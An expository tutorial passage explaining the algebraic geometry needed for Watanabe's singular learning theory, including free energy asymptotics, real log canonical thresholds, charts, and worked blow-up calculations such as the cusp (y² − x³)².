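# The minimal algebraic geometry needed to read Watanabe's singular learning theory

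## What Watanabe's theory proves and where geometry enters

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics. It describes how Bayesian learning behaves when many different parameter values give the same probability model, as they normally do in neural networks, mixture models, hidden Markov models and matrix factorisations. Sumio Watanabe, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, has developed it since the late 1990s. Its central result is a formula for how well such a model accounts for n data points when n is large. Two numbers in the formula come from the shape of the set of best parameters, and finding them takes some algebraic geometry, the study of the solution sets of equations.

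### The statistical setting

Data points X_1, …, X_n come independently from a density q(x), the true distribution, which nobody knows. A statistician proposes a model, meaning a family of densities p(x|w) in which the parameter w = (w_1, …, w_d) ranges over a closed and bounded set W, and a prior φ(w), a density that weights the parameters before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood p(X_1|w) ⋯ p(X_n|w) and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. The outcome is the posterior, the weighting of the parameters once the data are in. The rescaling constant matters in its own right. It is the marginal likelihood, the probability density that model and prior together give to the whole sample, and the free energy is minus its logarithm:

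F_n = −log ∫ p(X_1|w) ⋯ p(X_n|w) φ(w) dw.

A lower free energy means that the model gave the data a higher probability, so statisticians use free energy to compare models. The expected increase in free energy from n data points to n + 1 also equals the expected log loss in forecasting point n + 1. This is because the Bayesian forecast, which is the average of p(x|w) over the posterior, equals the marginal likelihood of n + 1 points divided by that of n, and free energy is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood.

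How F_n grows depends on one function of the parameter. Write L(w) for the expected loss −E[log p(X|w)], with the expectation over q, and L_n(w) for the same loss averaged over the sample. Let w_0 be a parameter at which L is smallest. The log density ratio f(x,w) = log[p(x|w_0)/p(x|w)] measures how much worse w does than w_0 on a single observation x, and its expectation is

K(w) = E[f(X,w)] = L(w) − L(w_0).

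K is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the optimal parameters. If some parameter reproduces q exactly, K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model at w, the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another. There may be many optimal parameters. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, a survey of the field, assumes that they all give the same density, so that the choice of w_0 makes no difference. Taking out the loss of the best parameter leaves

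F_n = nL_n(w_0) − log ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where K_n(w) is the sample average of the f(X_i,w). For large n the exponential is negligible except near the zeros of K, and the whole problem comes down to how K behaves there.

### Regular and singular models

A model is regular, for a given truth q, if it has exactly one optimal parameter and the Hessian of K (its matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite there, so that K curves upward in every direction. Otherwise the model is singular. In deep learning the second condition fails, since the rank of the Hessian near a trained parameter is generally far smaller than the number of parameters, according to Watanabe's *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024).

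The smallest useful example is a regression with one coefficient too many. Let y = abx + noise, where the noise is standard normal and the parameter is w = (a, b) in the square from −1 to 1 in each direction, with a uniform prior. Suppose that in truth ab = 0, so that y is pure noise and x has no effect on it. For a regression of this kind K is half the mean squared difference between the model's prediction and the true one, here ½a²b²E[x²]. Scale the inputs so that E[x²] = 2, and

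K(a, b) = a²b².

The optimal parameters fill both coordinate axes, which cross at the origin, so the optimum is no longer unique and the surface around it is no longer bowl-shaped. At a point (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, the only nonzero second derivative is 2a², in the b direction. At the origin, all second derivatives are zero.

A model can be singular even if its set of optimal parameters has no singular point, meaning a point where the set fails to look like a smooth curve. If the truth were at ab = ¼, K would be (ab − ¼)², and the optimal parameters would form two smooth arcs of a hyperbola. The model would still be singular because the best parameter would not be unique. With the truth at ab = 0, the optimal set has a singular point at the origin.

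### Why the Gaussian approximation fails

In a regular model, the classical argument replaces K near w_0 by its second-order Taylor expansion. The integral of exp(−nK) then becomes a Gaussian integral, equal to (2π/n)^(d/2) divided by the square root of the Hessian's determinant. Its negative logarithm is (d/2) log n plus a constant. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains the (d/2) log n term geometrically. The posterior concentrates in a ball of radius about n^(−1/2), whose prior volume is of order n^(−d/2), so each parameter contributes (1/2) log n. Statisticians use this penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

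For K = a²b² the determinant is zero at every optimal parameter, so the formula divides by zero. Dropping the flat direction and keeping a Gaussian across each line works only away from the crossing. Without sampling noise, the posterior is proportional to exp(−na²b²), and for fixed a it is Gaussian in b with standard deviation 1/(|a|√(2n)). With n = 100 this is 0.07 at a = 1 but 0.7 at a = 0.1, where the bell is nearly as wide as the square. The ridge of high posterior density therefore widens toward the origin and merges with the ridge along the other axis. Bhattacharya, Pati and colleagues plot this density for n = 100 on one quadrant in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, and its contours look nothing like the ellipses of a normal distribution.

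At the crossing, the quadratic approximation to K is the zero function, so counting effective parameters by the rank of the Hessian would give zero. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an online introduction to the theory, rightly dismisses this answer as ridiculous, since K is not identically zero near the crossing.

The integral is still easy to estimate by adding up the slices. Each contributes about √(π/n)/|a|, as long as |a| is larger than about 1/√n (closer in, the slice runs into the edges of the square). Integrating 1/|a| from 1/√n to 1 on both sides of the origin gives log n, so the whole integral behaves like a constant times n^(−1/2) log n. Minus its logarithm is

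½ log n − log log n + constant.

For two parameters, the Gaussian approximation would have given a penalty of log n. At n = 1000, ignoring constants, that is about 6.9, while the true penalty is about 1.5.

The problem persists with more data. *Regular and Singular Models*, an online notebook, redraws Watanabe's pictures of a mixture model's posterior for twelve simulated samples. At n = 1000, the posterior clouds are still stretched, and their shape depends on the particular sample.

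### The free energy formula

Watanabe's theorem says that the pattern in the example is general:

F_n = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

The first term is the loss of the best parameter on the sample, which learning within the model cannot avoid. The learning coefficient λ is a positive rational number that algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. The multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d. The remainder O_p(1) is random but bounded in probability, meaning that for any small probability there is a bound that the remainder exceeds with at most that probability for all large n.

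In a regular model with a prior that is positive at w_0, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to the classical one. In the crossed-lines example, λ = ½ and m = 2. If the prior is positive wherever K is zero, λ never exceeds d/2, and in singular models it is often much smaller. When λ is smaller, using d/2 in the penalty overpenalizes the model by (d/2 − λ) log n, as *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) points out. The name "learning coefficient" comes from prediction. Going from n to n + 1 data points raises λ log n by about λ/n, which is the leading term of the Bayesian forecast's expected excess loss when the model contains the true distribution.

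The formula also holds for each region of parameter space separately, with that region's own λ and m. *Patterning* (2026), a paper on neural network interpretability, uses it in this form. If two regions fit the data equally well, the ratio of the posterior weight of the region with the smaller λ to that of the other grows roughly like n raised to the difference between their λ's.

The theorem requires K to be analytic, that is, equal to a convergent power series near every point. It also requires the log density ratio to have what Watanabe calls relatively finite variance, which means that E[f(X,w)²] is at most a constant times K(w). This second condition holds if the model is regular or contains the truth. A singular model that does not contain the truth can violate it, and the free energy then grows differently.

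### The two obstacles

Slicing worked because a²b² is simple. For a general K there are two obstacles, and Watanabe's 2022 survey presents algebraic geometry as the way to remove both.

The factor exp(−nK(w)) is close to 1 where K(w) is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K(w) is well above it, so its integral over the prior is roughly the prior volume of the set where K(w) < 1/n. We therefore need to know how fast the volume of the set K(w) < ε shrinks as ε goes to zero. Around a bowl-shaped minimum, the set is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so its volume shrinks like ε^(d/2). Around a singular point, the set is not an ellipsoid. Bhattacharya and colleagues explain that no smooth change of coordinates will straighten the zero set near such a point, so the integral can't be simplified in the ordinary way.

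The other obstacle lies in the randomness of the sample. The free energy contains K_n, not K, and the difference has to stay under control exactly where K is tiny. Watanabe writes

nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) ξ_n(w),

where ξ_n(w) = (1/√n) Σ [K(w) − f(X_i,w)]/√K(w).

Where K(w) is positive, ξ_n(w) is a normalised sum of independent terms with mean zero, so it is approximately normal for large n by the central limit theorem. At an optimal parameter, f and K are both zero, so each term has the form 0/0.

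This happens in the regression example. For an observation (x, y), the term [K − f]/√K equals ±xy + |ab|(1 − x²/2), where the sign is that of ab. Its limit at the a-axis is xy from one side and −xy from the other, so no value assigned on the axis makes ξ_n continuous there.

The ambiguity can go beyond a choice between two signs. Bhattacharya and colleagues repeat an example from Watanabe's 2009 book, the ratio (aX + bY)/√(a² + b²), where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. Along a ray that leaves the origin at angle θ, this ratio equals X cos θ + Y sin θ, which always has variance 1 but is a different random variable for each direction. The ratio therefore has infinitely many candidate limits at the origin, with no way to choose among them.

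### Where the theory comes from and who reads it

The idea dates from two conference papers. In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* (1999), Watanabe proved that if the model contains the truth, the average free energy, minus the entropy term, stays within a constant of λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. He also showed how to compute λ and m by resolution of singularities, a change of coordinates that simplifies K near its zeros. His example was a small neural network, a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx), with the true function equal to zero. The network has four parameters, so the classical value of λ would be 2, but the correct value is 2/3.

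*Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* (Watanabe, 2000) opens with the sentence "Algebraic geometry is essential to learning theory." The reason it gives is that the almost optimal parameters do not form an ellipsoid, so no quadratic approximation works. It also proves that whether λ is small depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that does not depend on the coordinates, is zero at a model's singular parameters, and under it λ is at least d/2.

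Statisticians now read the theory for model comparison, and algebraists read it for its invariants, as in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026). AI alignment researchers read it because they hope λ will help distinguish networks that fit the same data by different internal mechanisms. Levine cautions, though, that the theorem is about Bayesian learning and not directly about gradient descent. Geoffrey Irving has explained that Resolution, the alignment nonprofit he founded in 2026, took its name partly from resolution of singularities. *Singular Learning Theory*, a reference page for alignment researchers, lists the two standard books as the gray book (2009) and the green book (2018). They look forbidding because the proofs combine algebraic geometry with zeta functions, Schwartz distributions and the theory of random functions, and few readers have encountered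 all of these.

Those proofs use little geometry. They need real analytic functions, because K is one and because such functions can have factors, as polynomials can. They also need charts, the patches of coordinates that cover a curved space, because the new coordinates seldom fit together into a single system. Blow-ups replace a point with the set of directions in which one can approach it, which is the information missing from the ratio (aX + bY)/√(a² + b²). The proofs also rely on one theorem, which Watanabe quotes without proof. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a finite number of blow-ups turns any such K, in every chart, into a product of powers of the coordinates.

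## Real analytic functions, zero sets and local coordinates

Before reading Hironaka's theorem, readers need to know which functions are analytic, what their zero sets can look like, and how to integrate over a space that no single coordinate system covers. *Singularity theory* (2009), the second chapter of Watanabe's grey book, explains this material, most of which is multivariable calculus under less familiar names.

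### Analytic functions and smooth functions

A real analytic function is smooth, meaning it has derivatives of every order, and near each point of its domain it equals its Taylor series at that point. Polynomials, exp, sin and tanh are analytic, and so are their sums, products and compositions. The rectifier max(0, x), a common component of neural networks, has a corner at zero, so it is neither smooth nor analytic.

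Analytic functions of one variable are easy to factor. Suppose F(0) = 0 and F is not identically zero near 0. Its power series has a first nonzero term c_k x^k, so

F(x) = x^k (c_k + c_(k+1) x + …).

The bracket is nonzero at x = 0, and therefore near 0, so it is a unit. A change of coordinate can absorb this unit. For example, 1 − cos x = x²/2 − x⁴/24 + … = 2 sin²(x/2), which is u² in the coordinate u = √2 sin(x/2).

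Smooth functions need not factor in this way. The standard counterexample is F(x) = exp(−1/x²), with F(0) = 0. Away from zero, each derivative is F(x) times a polynomial in 1/x. Since F(x) goes to zero faster than any power of x as x → 0, every derivative at 0 exists and equals 0. The Taylor series at 0 is therefore zero, yet F is positive everywhere else. Mathematicians call such a function flat at 0.

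No change of coordinates turns this F into a power times a unit. Let x = g(u), where g is smooth and g(0) = 0. Near 0, |g(u)| is at most a constant times |u|, so F(g(u)) goes to zero faster than any power of u. But u^k times a unit is, in absolute value, at least a positive constant times |u|^k near 0, so they cannot be equal. Since g does not need to be invertible here, resolution maps are ruled out as well.

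The free energy formula would also fail for a flat K. If a one-parameter model had K(w) = exp(−1/w²), then K(w) < ε would hold exactly when |w| < 1/√(log(1/ε)). This interval shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε. The free energy penalty would then grow like ½ log log n, which doesn't match λ log n for any positive λ.

The main obstacle to resolving the singularities of smooth functions is flatness, where a function has a zero Taylor series at a point but is not zero near it, more than the failure of power series to converge. Bierstone and Milman, in *Resolution of singularities in Denjoy-Carleman classes*, prove a version of Hironaka's theorem for certain classes of smooth functions, some of which include non-analytic functions. In these classes, a function with a zero Taylor series at a point must be zero near that point. The classes must also allow division by a coordinate,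 so that if F is zero wherever x_1 = 0, then F = x_1 H for some H in the same class. The first condition excludes exp(−1/x²), which can be divided by x any number of times without becoming a unit, that is, a function that is nonzero at 0.

### Which statistical models are analytic

Watanabe's proofs need more than an analytic K, because the sample enters through the log density ratio f(x,w). *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) assumes, as is typical, that near each optimal parameter f equals a power series in w whose coefficients are functions of x with finite mean square under q. Averaging over x then gives a power series for K. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) uses a similar condition, but allows w to take complex values near W. Simon Pepin Lehalleur's lecture slides, *Singular Learning Theory*, call analyticity of the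 model the key assumption and add that most models in statistics and machine learning satisfy it.

A very ordinary mixture model does not. Suppose that the truth is a standard normal distribution and the model is (1 − w)N(0,1) + wN(1,1), with a weight w between 0 and 1. Then

K(w) = −E[log(1 + wT)], where T = exp(X − ½) − 1.

The Taylor coefficient of w^k at w = 0 is (−1)^k E[T^k]/k. Because T contains the exponential of a normal variable, E[T^k] grows roughly like exp(k(k − 1)/2), and the tenth coefficient is about 3.5 × 10¹⁸. The series therefore converges only at w = 0, so K is smooth but not analytic at this optimal parameter. *Guaranteed bounds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of univariate mixtures* (2016) contains a proof along these lines, adapted from a 2004 report in Japanese by Watanabe, Keisuke Yamazaki and Miki Aoyagi.

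The theory still applies to this K, though, because K is not flat. According to Watanabe's 2022 survey, the same theory holds whenever K is an analytic function times a positive function. Here E[T] = 0 and E[T²] = e − 1, so K(w) is the analytic function w² times a positive function that is close to (e − 1)/2 near zero.

### Zero sets and their singular points

An analytic set is the set of common zeros of some analytic functions. If the functions are polynomials, it is also an algebraic set. The optimal parameters of a model form an analytic set, since they are the zeros of K.

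If an analytic function on a connected region is not identically zero, its zero set has volume zero. This can fail for smooth functions. For example, the function equal to exp(−1/x²) for x > 0 and zero for x ≤ 0 is smooth, but it is zero on half the line. The parameter region W also has to be reasonable, so Pepin Lehalleur asks that it be defined by analytic inequalities. The square in the regression example is defined by 1 − a² ≥ 0 and 1 − b² ≥ 0.

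The singular points of a set defined by F_1 = … = F_p = 0 can be found from the matrix of partial derivatives, which has one row for each function and one column for each of the d coordinates. If the rows are linearly independent at every point of the set, then the set is smooth and has dimension d − p, by the implicit function theorem. A point of the set is singular if the rank there is lower than its usual value on the set. For a single equation F = 0, the singular points are those where F and all its partial derivatives are zero.

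In *WAIC and WBIC with R Stan* (2023), a textbook on Watanabe's theory, Joe Suzuki checks cubic curves such as y² = x³ − 3x + 2 for singular points. Moving everything to the left gives a function with partial derivatives 3 − 3x² and 2y, which are both zero at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Only (1, 0) lies on the curve, and the curve crosses itself there. For the crossed lines ab = 0, the partial derivatives are b and a, so the only singular point is the origin.

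The test gives wrong answers if one picks the wrong equation. For example, the b-axis is the zero set of both a and a², but the derivatives of a² vanish along the whole axis, even though a line has no singular points. The correct test uses functions that generate the set's ideal, which consists of all the analytic functions vanishing on the set. For the b-axis, a alone generates the ideal. K is never negative, so each of its zeros is a minimum and its first derivatives vanish there. Applying the test to K itself would therefore make every optimal parameter singular, even in a regular model. In his slides, Pepin Lehalleur uses "singularity of a function" for a point where the function and its first derivatives vanish, so every optimal parameter is a singularity of K in that sense.

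The equation x² + y² = 0 has only one real solution, the origin, although one equation in the plane usually defines a curve. Over the complex numbers, x² + y² factors as (x + iy)(x − iy), so its zero set consists of two lines that cross at the origin, which is a singular point. The real zero set has no singularity, because x and y generate the functions that vanish at the origin and their derivative matrix is the identity, which has rank 2.

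Over the reals, any system of equations F_1 = … = F_p = 0 has the same solutions as the single equation F_1² + … + F_p² = 0. In regression, K is an average of squares, so the single equation K = 0 can be equivalent to many equations, and the optimal set can have any dimension below d.

### Charts and the projective line

A d-dimensional manifold is a space that looks like Euclidean space near each of its points. More exactly, open pieces cover it, and each piece has a chart, a one-to-one map onto an open subset of d-dimensional Euclidean space that is continuous in both directions. The numbers that a chart assigns to a point are the point's local coordinates. Where two pieces overlap, a point has two sets of coordinates, and the formula that converts one set into the other is a change of coordinates. If all these formulas are analytic, the manifold is analytic. (The definition also requires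 that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, which rules out some pathological spaces.)

The example that matters most for resolution is the projective line, whose points are the lines through the origin of the plane. Write [x : y] for the line through the point (x, y), where x and y are not both zero. Multiplying both numbers by the same nonzero constant gives the same line, so only their ratio counts. Two charts cover the space:

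- Where x ≠ 0, the coordinate is the slope v = y/x.
- Where y ≠ 0, the coordinate is u = x/y.

The slope chart, with coordinate v, misses only the vertical line, where u = 0, and the chart with coordinate u misses only the horizontal line, where v = 0. Every other line lies in both charts, and the change of coordinates u = 1/v is analytic there because v is nonzero. As a line turns past the vertical, its slope goes to +∞ and returns from −∞, while u passes through zero. The space of lines is therefore a closed loop, and no single chart covers all of it.

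The lines through the origin in d-dimensional space form a projective space of dimension d − 1, which has d charts. The coordinates in the i-th chart are the other coordinates divided by the i-th. A blow-up replaces a point with such a projective space, and the charts of the blow-up come from the charts of that space.

### Integrals on a manifold

Bayesian quantities are integrals over parameters, so a change of coordinates has to account for volume. For a map w = g(u) between spaces of the same dimension, the Jacobian determinant g′(u) is the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives of g. Its absolute value is the factor by which g stretches small volumes near u. If g is one-to-one apart from a set of volume zero,

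∫ G(w) φ(w) dw = ∫ G(g(u)) φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| du.

Watanabe interprets this as an equivalence between two statistical problems, the model p(x|w) with prior φ(w) and the model p(x|g(u)) with prior φ(g(u))|g′(u)|.

Polar coordinates are a familiar case. If a = r cos θ and b = r sin θ, the Jacobian determinant is r. The uniform prior on the square [−1, 1]² has density ¼, which becomes r/4 in polar coordinates and so vanishes at r = 0. The map also fails to be one-to-one there, because it sends every angle to the origin. Resolution maps behave this way too, which is why the exponents h of the Jacobian appear in λ alongside the exponents k of K.

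Two more definitions, compact and proper, explain why finitely many charts are enough. A set is compact if any collection of open sets that covers it includes finitely many that already cover it. In Euclidean space, this means closed and bounded. A map is proper if the preimage of every compact set, meaning the set of points the map sends into it, is also compact. The projection (u, v) ↦ u from the plane to a line is not proper, because the preimage of [0, 1] is an infinite strip. If v ranges over the projective line instead, that preimage is a compact band and the projection is proper. For a proper resolution map, the preimage of the compact region W is compact, so finitely many charts cover it. λ is then the smallest of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive.

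Charts overlap, so adding up their integrals would count some points more than once. A partition of unity prevents this. It is a family of smooth functions ρ_α, one for each chart, with values between 0 and 1. Each ρ_α is zero outside a closed region inside its own chart, and the functions add up to 1 at every point. The integral of G is then the sum of the integrals of ρ_α G over the charts.

These functions cannot be analytic, since an analytic function that is zero on a nonempty open subset of a connected manifold is zero everywhere on it. Suzuki constructs them from exponentials much like exp(−1/x²). Their flatness is not a problem here, because ρ_α multiplies the prior and does not change K. He also cuts a cube around the origin of each chart into 2^d smaller cubes according to the signs of the coordinates, then flips signs so that every coordinate runs from 0 to 1.

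Calculations by hand are often simpler if we cut the space into pieces that each lie in one chart. On the projective line, a line at angle θ has slope v = tan θ, so dθ = dv/(1 + v²), and the lines with |v| ≤ 1 contribute π/2 to the total angle. For the steeper lines, substituting v = 1/u gives a Jacobian factor of 1/u², so the integrand becomes 1/(1 + u²), and the range |u| ≤ 1 contributes another π/2. The total is π, the full range of directions for a line.

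### Two meanings of "singular"

In geometry, "singular" describes a point of a set, while in statistics it describes a model relative to a given truth. A model can be singular even when its set of optimal parameters has no singular point. The hyperbola ab = ¼ is one example, and K(a, b) = a² is a simpler one. This K arises from the regression y = ax + noise, with E[x²] = 2 and true coefficient zero, if one adds a second parameter b that has no effect on the predictions. The model is singular because the optimal parameters fill the b-axis, but that axis is a smooth line.

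Here λ = ½, as for a regular model with a alone. In general, if the optimal set is smooth, K curves upward in every direction across it and the prior is positive, λ is half the number of directions across the set. (Pepin Lehalleur's slides have the dimension of the set itself in this formula, which must be a slip: it would give every regular model λ = 0.)

Suzuki remarks in chapter 7 that whether a point is regular in statistics is, in a sense, unrelated to whether it is singular in algebraic geometry. He reasons that Hironaka's theorem gives a normal crossing form at every optimal parameter, singular or not, and that Watanabe's theory uses only this form. We can test this remark on two more functions.

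| K(a, b) | Optimal parameters | Singular points of that set | Model | Already in normal crossing form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | the origin | none | regular | no |
| a² | the b-axis | none | singular | yes |
| a²b² | both axes | the origin | singular | yes |

The last column supports his claim. The only function in the table that needs new coordinates is a² + b², which belongs to the regular model. This function vanishes only at the origin. In any coordinates centred there, a product of powers of the coordinates that vanishes at the origin also vanishes along a whole coordinate line, so a² + b² cannot be written as such a product.

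The two senses of "singular" are related, but only in one direction. The optimal set of a regular model is a single point, which is smooth, so if the optimal set has a singular point, the model must be singular. However, the optimal set of a singular model need not have a singular point.

The name "resolution of singularities" is a little misleading for a reader of Watanabe. The zero set of a²b² has a singularity where the two axes cross, but his proofs can leave it as it is because a²b² is already a product of powers of the coordinates.

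## How to blow up a point and read off the exponents

No coordinates centred at the origin turn a² + b² into a product of powers. Blowing up the origin replaces it with a projective line and turns the function into a square times a unit.

### The blow-up of the plane at the origin

For the two parameters x and y, the blow-up is the set of pairs consisting of a point (x, y) and a line [x′ : y′] through the origin that contains that point, which means xy′ = yx′. A point other than the origin lies on exactly one such line, so it appears in one pair, while the origin lies on all of them and appears once for each line. The pairs whose point is the origin form the exceptional curve, which is a copy of the projective line.

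The two charts of the projective line give two charts of the blow-up:

- Where the line is not vertical, the coordinates are u = x and the slope v, so (x, y) = (u, uv). The Jacobian determinant is u, and the exceptional curve is u = 0.
- Where the line is not horizontal, the coordinates are s = y and t = x′/y′, so (x, y) = (st, s). The Jacobian determinant is −s, with absolute value |s|, and the exceptional curve is s = 0.

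Where the charts overlap, s = uv and t = 1/v.

The map g from the blow-up to the plane sends each pair of a point and a line to the point. Away from the origin nothing has changed, because the point determines its line. If x ≠ 0, then u = x and v = y/x, and both formulas are analytic. Over the origin, v can take any value. The lines y = x and y = −x, which cross in the plane, become v = 1 and v = −1 in the first chart, so they meet the exceptional curve at different points and no longer cross.

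We can check the Jacobian on the square where |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1. The part with |y| ≤ |x| corresponds to |u| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 1, and the integral of |u| over that region is 2, which is half the area of the square. The other chart gives the other half. Without the factor |u|, each chart would contribute 4, and the total would be 8 instead of 4.

### The procedure

To find λ for a given K, start at an optimal parameter, move it to the origin, and repeat these steps:

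1. Substitute the formulas of each chart into K.
2. Factor out the highest possible power of each coordinate. The exponents are the numbers 2k_j.
3. Write the Jacobian in the same coordinates and read off the exponents h_j. After several blow-ups, the Jacobian is the product of the Jacobians of all the steps, rewritten in the newest coordinates.
4. Look for zeros of the leftover factor along the whole exceptional curve. Wherever it is nonzero it is a unit, and K is in normal crossing form there.
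5. Where the leftover factor is zero, move that point to the origin of the chart and blow up again.

Step 5 has one exception. If the leftover factor is a power of a function that can serve as a coordinate alongside the ones already factored out, you can use that function as a coordinate and stop.

Each coordinate with k_j > 0 then gives a ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and λ is the smallest ratio across all charts, because that ratio determines how slowly the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks. The prior is positive in all the examples here, so h comes from the Jacobian alone. *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Hirose, 2023) draws the repeated blow-ups as a tree, in which each chart branches into the charts of its own blow-up. The tree is also useful when working by hand, because it makes it easy to see any branch that does not end in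 normal crossing form. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that well-chosen blow-ups reach this form after finitely many steps.

For K = x² + y², one blow-up is enough. In the first chart,

K = u² + u²v² = u²(1 + v²).

The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it is a unit everywhere. The exponents are 2k = 2 and h = 1, and the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The second chart gives s²(1 + t²) and the same ratio. So λ = 1 and m = 1. This value of λ agrees with d/2 for a regular model with two parameters.

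### A second blow-up: K = y² + x⁴

This K still vanishes only at the origin, but its Hessian there has rank 1, so the model is singular. The second chart is the easy one. Substituting (x, y) = (st, s) gives

K = s² + s⁴t⁴ = s²(1 + s²t⁴).

On the exceptional curve s = 0 the leftover factor equals 1. The Jacobian is |s|, and the ratio is again 1.

In the first chart, (x, y) = (u, uv) gives

K = u²v² + u⁴ = u²(v² + u²).

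On the exceptional curve u = 0, the leftover factor equals v². Where v ≠ 0, this factor is a unit and the ratio is 1. The factor vanishes at v = 0, which corresponds to the direction of the x-axis. At that point K is u² times the sum of squares from the previous example, so it needs another blow-up. Subscripts count the blow-ups, so u_2 and v_2 are the coordinates after the second one. The Jacobian of the first blow-up, |u|, must be multiplied by the Jacobian of the second.

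With (u, v) = (u_2, u_2v_2),

K = u_2⁴(1 + v_2²), and the Jacobian is |u| · |u_2| = u_2².

The ratio is (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. With (u, v) = (s_2t_2, s_2),

K = s_2⁴t_2²(1 + t_2²), and the Jacobian is |u| · |s_2| = s_2²|t_2|.

Here s_2 gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 and t_2 gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Every leftover factor is now a unit, so λ = 3/4. No chart has two coordinates that attain 3/4, so m = 1.

Anyone who works only in the (s, t) chart finds a valid normal crossing form and gets λ = 1, the value for a regular model. This value is too large, but nothing in that chart shows this.

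A real statistical model leads to the same calculation. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, takes an equal mixture of two binomial distributions, each counting successes in two trials. One has success probability ½ + y − x and the other ½ + x, while the true distribution is a single binomial with probability ½. Then

K = y² + 8x⁴ + 8x²y² − 16x³y + …

He blows up twice, at the same points as above, and checks the leftover factor at every point of each exceptional curve. In the final charts, the extra terms still contain a positive power of the exceptional coordinate after factoring, so they vanish on the exceptional curve and cannot make the leftover factor zero there. He finds the ratios 1, 1, 3/4 and 3/4.

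### Three blow-ups: the cusp

The curve y² = x³ has a sharp point at the origin, called a cusp. We take K = (y² − x³)², because y² − x³ is negative at some points and K cannot be. This K comes from a regression with prediction (y² − x³)z, where the input z has E[z²] = 2 and the true coefficient is zero. It is easier to resolve y² − x³ first and square at the end.

The first blow-up gives

- s²(1 − st³) in the chart (x, y) = (st, s),
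- u²(v² − u) in the chart (x, y) = (u, uv).

The (s, t) chart is finished near the exceptional curve, because 1 − st³ equals 1 where s = 0. In the other chart, the leftover factor v² − u vanishes on a parabola, which is smooth. This is enough if the goal is only to make the curve itself smooth. *Blowing up, tangent cone and embedded resolution of plane curves*, a textbook chapter, divides out the powers of the exceptional coordinate and shows that what remains is smooth. Normal crossing form also requires that u and v² − u can both be coordinates at the origin, and they cannot, because the parabola u = v² is tangent to the exceptional curve u = 0 there.

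The second blow-up, at (u, v) = (0, 0), gives

- −u_2³(1 − u_2v_2²) where (u, v) = (u_2, u_2v_2),
- s_2³t_2²(s_2 − t_2) where (u, v) = (s_2t_2, s_2).

The first expression is in normal crossing form near u_2 = 0. In the second, three lines pass through the origin: s_2 = 0, t_2 = 0 and s_2 = t_2. Any two of them could be coordinate axes, but not all three. A third blow-up, at this point, separates them:

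- u_3⁶v_3²(1 − v_3) where (s_2, t_2) = (u_3, u_3v_3),
- −s_3⁶t_3³(1 − t_3) where (s_2, t_2) = (s_3t_3, s_3).

The factor 1 − v_3 still vanishes at v_3 = 1, which is the exception to step 5. Near that point v_3 is a unit, and 1 − v_3 can replace v_3 as the coordinate alongside u_3. This new coordinate has exponent 1 and h = 0, so its ratio is 1. The point t_3 = 1 in the other chart is the same point.

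The table lists the finished charts. Each chart's Jacobian exponents come from multiplying the Jacobians of all the blow-ups leading to it. For instance, the Jacobian before the third blow-up is s_2²|t_2|. In the first new chart this becomes |u_3|³|v_3|, and the third blow-up multiplies it by |u_3|. Squaring the function doubles its exponents but doesn't change h, so each ratio for K is half the ratio for y² − x³.

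| Blow-ups | (x, y) | y² − x³ | Exponents h | Ratios for y² − x³ | Ratios for K = (y² − x³)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (st, s) | s²(1 − st³) | s: 1 | s: 1 | s: 1/2 |
| 2 | (u_2, u_2²v_2) | −u_2³(1 − u_2v_2²) | u_2: 2 | u_2: 1 | u_2: 1/2 |
| 3 | (u_3²v_3, u_3³v_3) | u_3⁶v_3²(1 − v_3) | u_3: 4, v_3: 1 | u_3: 5/6, v_3: 1 | u_3: 5/12, v_3: 1/2 |
| 3 | (s_3²t_3, s_3³t_3²) | −s_3⁶t_3³(1 − t_3) | s_3: 4, t_3: 2 | s_3: 5/6, t_3: 1 | s_3: 5/12, t_3: 1/2 |

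The threshold of y² − x³ is 5/6, and K = (y² − x³)² has λ = 5/12 and m = 1. The ratio 5/12 comes from the exceptional curve of the third blow-up. All the other ratios for K are ½, the same as at smooth points of the curve.

### Blowing up a line or a larger centre

In the plane, blowing up points is always enough. With three or more parameters it may not be, and one has to blow up a line or a larger smooth set, known as the centre. Choose coordinates in which the centre is x_1 = … = x_r = 0, with r between 2 and d. Hirose gives the substitution. There are r charts, and in the i-th one

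x_j = x_i x̃_j for every j ≤ r other than i,

while x_i and the coordinates after x_r stay as they are. The x̃_j are the new coordinates, and the Jacobian is |x_i|^(r − 1). If r = d, the centre is the origin.

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, work out K = (x² + y²)z². They substitute x = u and y = uv and leave z alone, which gives

K = u²z²(1 + v²), with Jacobian |u|.

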